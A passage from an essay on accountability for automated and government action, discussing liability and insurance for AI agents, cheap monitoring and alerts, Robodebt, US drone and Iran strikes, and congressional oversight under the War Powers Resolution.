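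Economists usually propose multiplying the damages by 1/*q*, so that each successful victim gets $5,000. Courts are often reluctant to do that. The alternative is to raise *q* by making firms keep records, telling people when an agent has affected them, and letting them sue as a group. Kolt's proposals for governing AI agents therefore combine liability with visibility. Passi and Singh want organisations that use agents to give investigators access to incident records and to have clear procedures for reporting failures. Without such rules, liability mostly protects people who already know they have been hurt.

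Insurance can add another overseer. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to inspect it, demand logs and charge more after an accident. But insurance can create moral hazard, because a company that pays the same premium however carelessly it behaves has little reason to improve. Utah's pilot programs are too new to show which effect will be stronger.

Liability works worst against governments. Taxpayers paid for Robodebt, not the ministers who defended it. The families of two men killed by a drone strike in Yemen in 2012 sued in the United States, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 because it thought judges should not second-guess such decisions. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the dismissal, but wrote separately that congressional oversight of the strikes was "a joke". The Pentagon can make voluntary payments to the families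 of civilians it kills, but it decided that they were not appropriate for any of the three Yemen strikes in its 2025 report.

### Making it cheaper to look

Overseers can make checking easier instead of making the action harder. Programs can already scan every command that an AI agent runs, and similar programs could protect outsiders if somebody specified what to look for. Robodebt would have been easy to detect because the number of cases rose so sharply. A simple alert to the Ombudsman whenever a department's debt notices doubled would have gone off almost at once, before anyone had complained to a newspaper.

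Cheap monitoring has also helped people outside government. Groups such as Airwars and the Yemen Data Project gather reports of air strikes remotely, and their totals let Congress see how far off the official figures might be. The Utah office says independent auditors will review its pilots' decision logs and test their safeguards.

But an alert helps only if someone investigates it properly. The Ombudsman received many warnings about Robodebt but accepted the department's explanation. In May 2026 the head of Central Command told the Senate Armed Services Committee that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used in Iran, although Airwars had recorded reports of civilian harm every day from the start of the war to the first ceasefire. Reports have become easier to collect, but investigating them still takes trained people, and Central Command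 reportedly had one such person.

### Overseers who would rather not know

All of these remedies would have to be adopted by the same legislators who neglect cheap actions. According to Just Security, a stronger War Powers Resolution would probably have to survive a presidential veto, as the original did in 1973, and that is hard to imagine now. Even if a legislature passes such a law, it can decline to enforce it. This dependence on legislators is the best objection to these remedies, and no procedure can fully answer it.

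Some procedures depend less than others on a willing majority. If an operation ends unless Congress renews it, its supporters have to act, rather than its opponents. Rules that let a minority act also help. For example, a single senator can force a vote on a war under the War Powers Resolution. These votes have not ended the Iran war or the boat strikes, but they make members take a public position, and Susan Collins and Thom Tillis both changed theirs with a deadline in mind. Courts, auditors and licensing boards can also act when most legislators would prefer not to.

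Such rules at least make neglect easier to see. Trump had to sign a public order to end the 2016 count of drone deaths, and newspapers reported it. Congress can lose a safeguard with much less notice when the law does not guarantee the safeguard's staff and funding. The Pentagon still has a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but its staff fell from 40 to nine in 2025. A critic quoted by The Intercept called what remained "a shell on paper with no budget".
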